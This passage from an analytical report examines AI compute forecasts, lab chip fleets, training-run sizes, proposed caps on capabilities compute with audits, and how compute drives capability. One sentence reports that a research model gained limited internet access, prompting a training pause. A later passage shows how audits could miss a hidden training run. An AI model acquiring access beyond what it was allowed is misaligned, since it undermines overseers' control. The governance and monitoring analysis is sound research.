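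Today's forecasts of AI power rest on better data than Huber and Mills had, such as satellite images of sites under construction. The 2007 forecast is the more useful warning because it started from good measurements and still underestimated how quickly efficiency would improve. Dean's forecast erred in the opposite direction, so power forecasts are not consistently too high or too low.

### How much one boom can tell us

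The record is too narrow to show that AI forecasts are always too low or to justify adjusting new ones upward. Almost all of the forecasts scored here date from 2023 to 2025, and most of the low ones were low because analysts didn't expect demand to take off as it did after ChatGPT. Since those misses share a cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to many. The sample is also partly self-selected, since Bajarin set out to explain why analysts had been too cautious and works for a firm that sells newer forecasts.

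Forecasters have also changed their methods. In 2023 and 2024 they assumed growth of around 30% a year, but now they start from the much faster growth of recent years. Raising Dean's forecast for 2025 by a factor of 2.5 to correct for the packaging miss would have changed it from 18 million to 45 million H100e. SemiAnalysis's large cuts in November and December show that forecasts can now move down as well as up, but nobody can check these revisions against outcomes yet.

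Past forecasts are a better guide to the size of errors than to their direction. Dean's forecast of the stock was off by about 11% after nine months and will probably be off by 10% to 35% after 20 months. The packaging forecast was off by more than a factor of two after a little over two years. A forecast made now for the end of 2028 also looks about two years ahead. If the central estimate is 240 million H100e, the total on the lower packaging path, an error of 35% either way gives a range of roughly 180 million to 325 million.

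If the forecast is 2.5 times too low, the total at the end of 2028 could be 600 million H100e, but it is almost impossible for the forecast to be 2.5 times too high. That would mean a total below 100 million, and current plans would bring it to about 120 million or 130 million by the end of 2027. Sales can collapse within a year, but chips already installed keep running, just as the fiber stayed in the ground after the telecom crash. Spending and additions have no such floor, so if the AI boom ended in 2028, forecasts of them could be far too high while the forecast of the total was only moderately wrong.

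## How much of the world's AI compute goes into building new models?

At the end of 2025, probably a fifth to a quarter of the world's running AI compute went to research and training at the five best-equipped AI labs. The final training of any one model took only a tiny part of that. Other compute went to answering customers' requests, choosing ads and posts for social media feeds, or work unrelated to frontier models.

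### Countries and owners

Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly 32 million H100e sold by mid-2026, about 23 million (72%) are in the US, 3 million (10%) are in China and 6 million are elsewhere. The gap between the two countries' largest data centers is wider. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

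Chinese companies probably use more than 10% of the total, because US export rules generally let them rent chips in other countries, as Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* notes. Smuggling adds some more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China illegally in 2024, but says smugglers probably couldn't bring in the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with US hyperscalers.

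Companies own most AI compute. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), their share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or a quarter of all AI compute sold by then. About three-quarters of Google's compute was in its own TPUs and the rest in Nvidia chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e.

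OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, so forecasters can't use ownership data such as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* to work out who is building models.

### What the labs use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the total compute that five labs had for research, training and inference. The table gives its median estimates in millions of H100e.

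| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 3.1× |
| All five | 1.47 | 6.15 | | 4.2× |

The five labs had 38% of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.6 million, or 22%, which is consistent with the estimate of under 4 million that Epoch AI published in May. If installation takes two quarters instead of one, the three labs' share would be 30%.

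The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has published the power capacity of the data centers it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To turn power into chips, Epoch assumes that OpenAI's fleet has the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts once its share of the server and network is included. A GB200, a Blackwell chip that counts as 2.5 H100e, needs about 2,090. With the mix that Epoch estimates, each megawatt runs about 945 H100e:

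1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model gives 1.74 million, partly because it allows for a small chance that OpenAI's figure includes cooling. A calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, which is a useful check because the bill is a different kind of evidence from the power figure. For 2024 the two methods agree less well, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

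Anthropic's total depends on an estimate by its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if its Trainium chips and TPUs were cheaper to rent.

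For Google DeepMind, Epoch has to guess how Google divides its fleet. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's work, including running its Gemini models, takes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, so nobody outside Google can say whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute.

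The remaining 10 million or so H100e had many users. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, take up roughly half of Meta's AI compute. Smaller language model developers, companies that run models anyone can download, and makers of image, video, biology and robotics models also use some. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that Epoch doesn't count in OpenAI's total, and including them could raise that total by as much as 25%.

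### Growth in 2026

OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Its computing power grew more than fourfold in 2025, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Its plan to roughly triple its compute spending suggested similar growth in 2026. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI thinks would mean roughly another fourfold increase in computing power. OpenAI internally forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027.

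Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent in all of 2025. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that these costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter. A company spending that much of its revenue on compute can't increase its compute much faster than its revenue for long unless investors pay the difference.

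### How a lab divides its compute

According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion went to research and development (R&D), and less than a third went to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that R&D's share at OpenAI was about half in 2025. If all five labs used between half and two-thirds of their compute for R&D, that came to 3.1 million to 4.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which gives the estimate of a fifth to a quarter of the world's running compute.

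Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs for released models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs.

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish some information about how it splits its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For the week of July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute and AI-driven R&D about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If R&D took two-thirds of all Anthropic's compute that week, safety work used about 4% of the total. These figures cover a single week and don't separate experiments from data generation or final training runs.

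Data generation is especially hard to measure because it looks like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. While the model attempts these tasks, the chips run it much as they would for a customer. A company's total for "inference" can therefore include compute used to build its next model.

In the forecast behind AI 2027, Dean projected that the leading AI company in 2027 would use 35% of its compute for experiments and 20% for synthetic training data. Training runs and outside customers would each take around 20%, and running the AIs that do the research would take 5% to 10%. Outside customers already get a larger share than Dean projected at OpenAI, and probably at Anthropic.

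### From a million chips to one model

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its rated speed. At 40% utilization, a million of them would take about three days to perform 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ ÷ (1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Yet most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, like Kaplan a co-founder, said that many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ operations and that some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

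At 40% utilization, Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. A model trained with 10²⁶ would use less than 1% of that. In practice, a lab trains a model on part of its fleet for longer:

| H100s used | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 8 years |

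Outsiders may have overestimated because they extended an old trend. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, and Epoch AI puts that at about twice GPT-4's total. GPT-4, released in 2023, therefore used around 2 × 10²⁵. The training compute of frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, though Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025. Three more years of growth at 4.5-fold would give:

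2 × 10²⁵ × 4.5³ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁷

That is 18 times Kaplan's threshold. One outside analysis, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, guessed that a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10²⁷.

Kaplan's statement does not rule that guess out, because it is about "most" of the models released, not the largest ones specifically. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) thinks Mythos and Fable probably used more than 10²⁶. The total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes, so the figure isn't low because Anthropic left out the later stages of training.

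Three things help explain how a company with so much compute can train models with so little. Better algorithms, which Kaplan considers the main source of recent progress, reduce the compute needed for a given result. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which matters to a company that serves each one to millions of people. Finally, the training total excludes the compute spent on experiments to choose the design.

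Counting operations also understates how long the chips are in use, because reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of text. Chips generating text often wait for data from memory. If utilization fell to 10%, the same 10²⁶ operations would occupy a million H100s for almost 12 days instead of three.

Anthropic could therefore train a much larger model without buying any chips, by using more of its fleet for a single training run and running it for longer. It could also double its fleet and use all the extra compute for customers and experiments. The size of the chip stock limits the largest possible training run, but most Claude models in 2026 were trained with far less compute than that limit allowed.

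### Why a lab's share can't rise forever

A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's total as long as it can take chips from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, when rising revenue and investors' money helped them secure a larger share of the supply. Sometimes a lab takes over existing chips, as when Anthropic rented Colossus 1 and SpaceX's own lab lost the use of it.

Competing for chips has become expensive. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October, or about $4.50 an hour per H100e. That is roughly three to four times the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI assumes Meta paid under long contracts in 2025, though contract terms may explain part of the difference.

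A lab's compute can also grow more slowly than the world's total, for example if the lab's funding runs short, which SemiAnalysis sees as a risk at OpenAI, or if its parent company prefers to sell the computing capacity. Google expects just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, and some of that serves DeepMind's competitors.

The lab's share changes according to the ratio of the two growth rates:

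share after n years = starting share × (lab's growth ÷ world's growth)ⁿ

Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five.

The world's stock is now growing more slowly than that, and the lower packaging path implies about 200 million H100e running at the end of 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million at the end of 2025. If their combined stock quadrupled every year for three years, they would have 188 million, or 94% of the total, leaving 6% for Google, Meta, China and everyone else.

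Their growth will almost certainly slow before then. The two companies' combined fleet would grow about 3.2-fold a year from 2025 if they had half of the world's running compute at the end of 2028, and 2.3-fold a year if their share stayed at the 2025 level of 18%. Forecasts that extend OpenAI's recent growth to 2028 assume that it can keep taking share from other users, but their remaining share is too small to sustain that growth.

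Once the labs have most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that continued fourfold growth would require capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Training pauses

Companies sometimes hold back compute for safety reasons, which chip sales data don't show. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by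 at least six weeks, to January.

Delaying one large training run may hardly slow progress if researchers can keep running smaller experiments, as Anthropic's researchers can. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

### Capping research on capabilities

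In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research, which would cover experiments as well as large training runs. AI companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In a hypothetical example, the share of a company's compute that improves capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share that only serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The initial 66% includes 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. Safety research and misuse screening also get more compute.

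Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share of compute used for capabilities at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces compute for capabilities by a factor of 4.4. A company would take about 13 months to make up the loss if its fleet quadrupled every year, or about 19 months if its fleet grew 2.5-fold a year. This calculation considers only compute and assumes that the company obeys the cap throughout. Under the cap, compute for capabilities would still grow with the fleet, but from a lower starting point.

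The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research, since generating data to train a safer model might also make it more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest rule but would remove the reason to move compute into safety research or products.

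Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that audits matter because a company could break almost any limit on AI research by using unmonitored chips. Anthropic also sees a role for such checks. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

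Kaplan's disclosure makes verification look harder. In an online supplement, Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could limit the error in a company's reported split to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. Six percent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 71,000 H100e. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days, enough to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. An audit that accurate could therefore miss an entire training run, though it could still confirm a large shift away from capabilities research.

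## How does more compute make models more capable?

Extra compute can improve an AI system in five ways. A developer can pretrain a larger model on more data, give it more reinforcement learning, let it reason longer about each task, run more copies at once, or test more ideas before training the next model. These experiments take up most of the research compute at OpenAI and probably at other labs, but there is much better public evidence on how pretraining compute affects capabilities.

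### Larger pretraining runs

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and the developer adjusts it to predict better. The loss measures its average error. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. As compute grows, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

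- **L(C)** is the loss of a model trained with C FLOP.
- **E** is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable.
- **A·C^(−a)** is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks.

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−a). If a is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, that factor is 0.79, so each tenfold increase removes about 21% of the remaining reducible loss. If E is 1.5 and the reducible loss starts at 0.5, the total loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90, 1.82 and 1.75 over three tenfold increases. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, which is about 1,000 times if a is 0.1 and about a million times if a is 0.05.

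*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) traces scaling laws for language models to two papers. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute over several orders of magnitude. They advised developers to use extra compute mainly to train larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so under their advice a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text.

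Those laws once covered nearly all of a lab's training compute. Pretraining made up 90% to 99% of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI. Developers have since added other steps, some of which don't appear in a model's official total. In distillation, for example, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model.

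### Why lower loss is not the same as more skill

A smooth improvement in prediction can look like a sudden jump in ability. One reason is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't decide whether an answer is right. Another is that skills can depend on many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time, it finishes 12% of its attempts without a mistake. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%.

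Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that loss is the key measure of progress, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. His post published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. A forecaster could not have predicted from those percentages that the last model would be able to do original mathematics.

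Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength at the end of pretraining, but showed in December 2026 that ranking finished models by loss can put them in the wrong order. The table gives Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The AECI is the capability index Anthropic uses.

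| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, the stages after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

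That change is hard to interpret. OpenAI measured loss on a small set of its own code, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Scaling laws also predict loss from compute, but the chart plots loss against release date, so it can't show how much of the recent drop came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

### More reinforcement learning

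Developers now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL). These models write out long chains of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

The early gains were very large. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on top of GPT-4o using less than 10% extra compute. Their published losses, about 0.904 for both, support the guess that they share a base model. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The same compute spent on further pretraining would barely have changed either score.

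Some of that growth can't be repeated. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If RL uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by only about 1.8, but the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 5.5. Once RL is a large part of training, it can't grow much faster than the developer's whole supply of compute.

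Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how the gains change as a run gets longer. They found that a model's success rate on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In a made-up example, success starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. Success then reaches 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The last tenfold increase uses the most compute but adds only about 3 percentage points.

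Better methods can raise the ceiling. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. The ceiling of one method's S-curve is therefore not a limit on RL in general.

Pretraining and RL also strengthen each other. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games, then used RL to improve them at chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of RL. When scores were not near the maximum, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed gain, which was larger for models pretrained on more games. The best share of compute to spend on RL also rose with the total budget, from about 20%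 for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. A mathematics model with a billion parameters showed a similar pattern, but all of these models are far smaller than frontier models.

Training a model with RL on one subject doesn't reliably improve it at others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 12 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse.

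Cheng and colleagues also tested how far ahead RL curves can predict. The curves were accurate up to about twice the compute used to fit them in mathematics, but less accurate in coding. In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues also predicted across a doubling of compute. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. On the lower packaging path, the world's running compute grows about 12-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, a much larger increase than any over which a published RL curve has been accurate.

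### More thinking per task

A trained model can use more compute by writing a longer chain of thought, making several attempts, or using tools such as a code interpreter. None of this adds to its training compute. OpenAI's o1 improved on GPT-4o partly because it thinks for longer, but nobody outside the company can cleanly separate that gain from the gain due to reinforcement learning.

Repeated attempts are easier to study. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is:

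1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once, and 100 give it more than 99%. Real problems, however, vary widely in difficulty. On a planning task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model solved 3.8% of problems on a single attempt before RL. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved practically all of them with 1,024 attempts at each. It solved 34%, so its chance of success on most of the problems was close to zero, and more attempts at those were nearly useless.

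RL sometimes helps with problems like these. It raised BoxNet scores to 9.9% with one attempt and 51% with 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, RL more often raised the score with one attempt but lowered it with 1,024, because the model came to use fewer ways of solving each problem. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, RL barely improved the success rate within 16 attempts, and more pretraining often improved it more.

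Repeated attempts are also useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, but it can't check a business plan in the same way, so generating more plans may only add to what people have to review.

A developer pays for a training run once, but every user who wants ten times as much thinking needs about ten times the compute. Long inputs can require even more compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the wait for GPT-5.6's first token grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the input roughly quadrupled the wait. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the wait grew almost in proportion to the input length.

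### More copies at once

Running more copies of a model gets more work done, even if no copy gets smarter. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one token, so an agent that works through a million tokens needs 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10% utilization, an H100 takes about 33 minutes to do this, so it could complete 43 such tasks a day. A million H100s could complete 43 million, and twice as many chips could complete twice as many tasks of the same difficulty.

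Copies can also work on one project together, but only on the parts that don't have to wait for each other. If 90% of a project can be split up, ten copies finish it about 5 times as fast as one, and 100 copies finish it about 9 times as fast. The speedup never exceeds 10 times, because the remaining 10% of the work must be done in sequence.

Li's figure for the capacity to run agents, which grew 4.6-fold in a year, is a better guide for this route than the growth in rated speed. But customers want most of that capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

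### More research experiments

Many experiments have to be fairly large because the results of small ones can be misleading. Khatri and colleagues found that some RL methods that looked better with little compute did worse with a lot of it.

The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. That is equivalent to about a million H100-hours, which Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied in under an hour. Frontier labs can therefore run many studies of a size that few universities could afford even once. How much progress each extra study brings is unclear, since a lab also needs good ideas to test and people or AI systems to interpret the results.

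### How capability scores rise with training compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models and found that capability scores rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in training compute.

The slope comes from comparisons within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe but differ in size. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units of capability. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.56 units. A tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 9 to 11 ECI points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is assigned a score of 130.

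The slope varied a lot between model families, from 0.28 units for Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for Llama 2. Frontier models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, its historical rate, that growth would explain a third of the progress at the lower slope and more than half at the higher one.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a bigger role at the frontier. They analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. On average, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, or a score of 90% to about 95%.

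Compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance across all 809 models, but 80% to 90% among the best models. The figures differ because the best models used far more compute than most, while models of similar size differed mainly in how well their developers had trained them. Even after accounting for release date and developer, a model near the top of the efficiency range needed only about one-fortieth as much compute as one near the bottom.

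The frontier result is weak evidence about models in 2026. The data ended just as reasoning models were spreading, and the best model in the final period was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model without reasoning training. Since then, some Claude models have advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The result also depends on treating training compute as an independent cause, although the companies that could afford the largest training runs also had large staffs and plenty of compute for experiments.

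### From compute growth to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that includes both training and experiments. It starts from the observation that, between about 2018 and 2025, METR's time horizon doubled every seven months and research compute grew exponentially at a steady rate.

1. **Training.** A model's time horizon H depends on its effective training compute: H = F(S·T). T is training compute and S is algorithmic efficiency. F can be any smooth function.
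2. **Experiments.** Algorithmic efficiency improves according to dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β)·X^λ, where X is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means that experiments return more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly.
3. **Steady growth.** Dividing by S gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to X^λ / S^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.
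4. **Horizon growth.** Let γ be the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. The horizon then grows at γ times the combined growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.
5. **One growth rate.** If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the result is:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates in the past, γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to that of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, increasing only training compute tenfold makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Increasing both training and experiment compute tenfold eventually makes it 7.7 times as long.

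Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute means going from quadrupling each year to doubling each year. At the slower rate, compute takes two years to grow fourfold instead of one. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 total compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly. The table compares the results with a forecast in which compute keeps growing at its historical rate.

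| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 2 years |
| 1 month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| 1 month | 80% | 7 years |

Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after the slowdown. If each doubling takes seven extra months, a milestone two doublings after the slowdown arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings after it arrives 42 months late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given time, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length.

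### Where the model could be wrong

The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips, because step 2 treats compute as the only input to research. Under this assumption, a billion AI researchers would achieve nothing extra with the same experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that the model would stop working if a software-only singularity began.

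An appendix adds human researchers as an input. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result changes much more if AI systems can do the research. With the same equation and compute growth falling from fourfold to twofold a year, research labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to cancel out the slowdown. Companies can't hire people that fast, but AI copies that become both more numerous and more skilled might provide enough labor. The equation assumes that labor can partly replace experiments, so extra labor will help less if researchers have to wait for the results of large training runs.

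Past data can't settle this, because all the inputs grew together. Staff numbers also rose steadily, so one could fit the same history by assuming the time horizon is proportional to the number of staff raised to the power of about 2.5. That model would predict no delay from a compute slowdown as long as OpenAI kept hiring at the same rate.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families that had the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On a logarithmic chart, time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. But the test covers only two families, estimates most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and examines the effect of compute for training, not compute for experiments. The line also flattens a little at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for these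 diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, so the steady growth that the derivation relies on may no longer hold. The predictions are also hard to check, since a horizon of a week or a month is far longer than the 16 hours that METR's older tasks could measure reliably.

The predicted slowdown in compute growth hasn't happened yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Chip forecasts suggest the slowdown could come around 2028. On the lower packaging path, the world's running compute grows only 2.1-fold that year, and a lab that already has a large share of it can't grow faster than the total for long.

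### Is compute a cause of progress or a companion?

Compute clearly has some causal effect on capability, because larger models trained with the same recipe do better. It is harder to say how much of the overall progress compute caused, and there may be no single answer. The table shows made-up capability scores for two algorithms at two scales.

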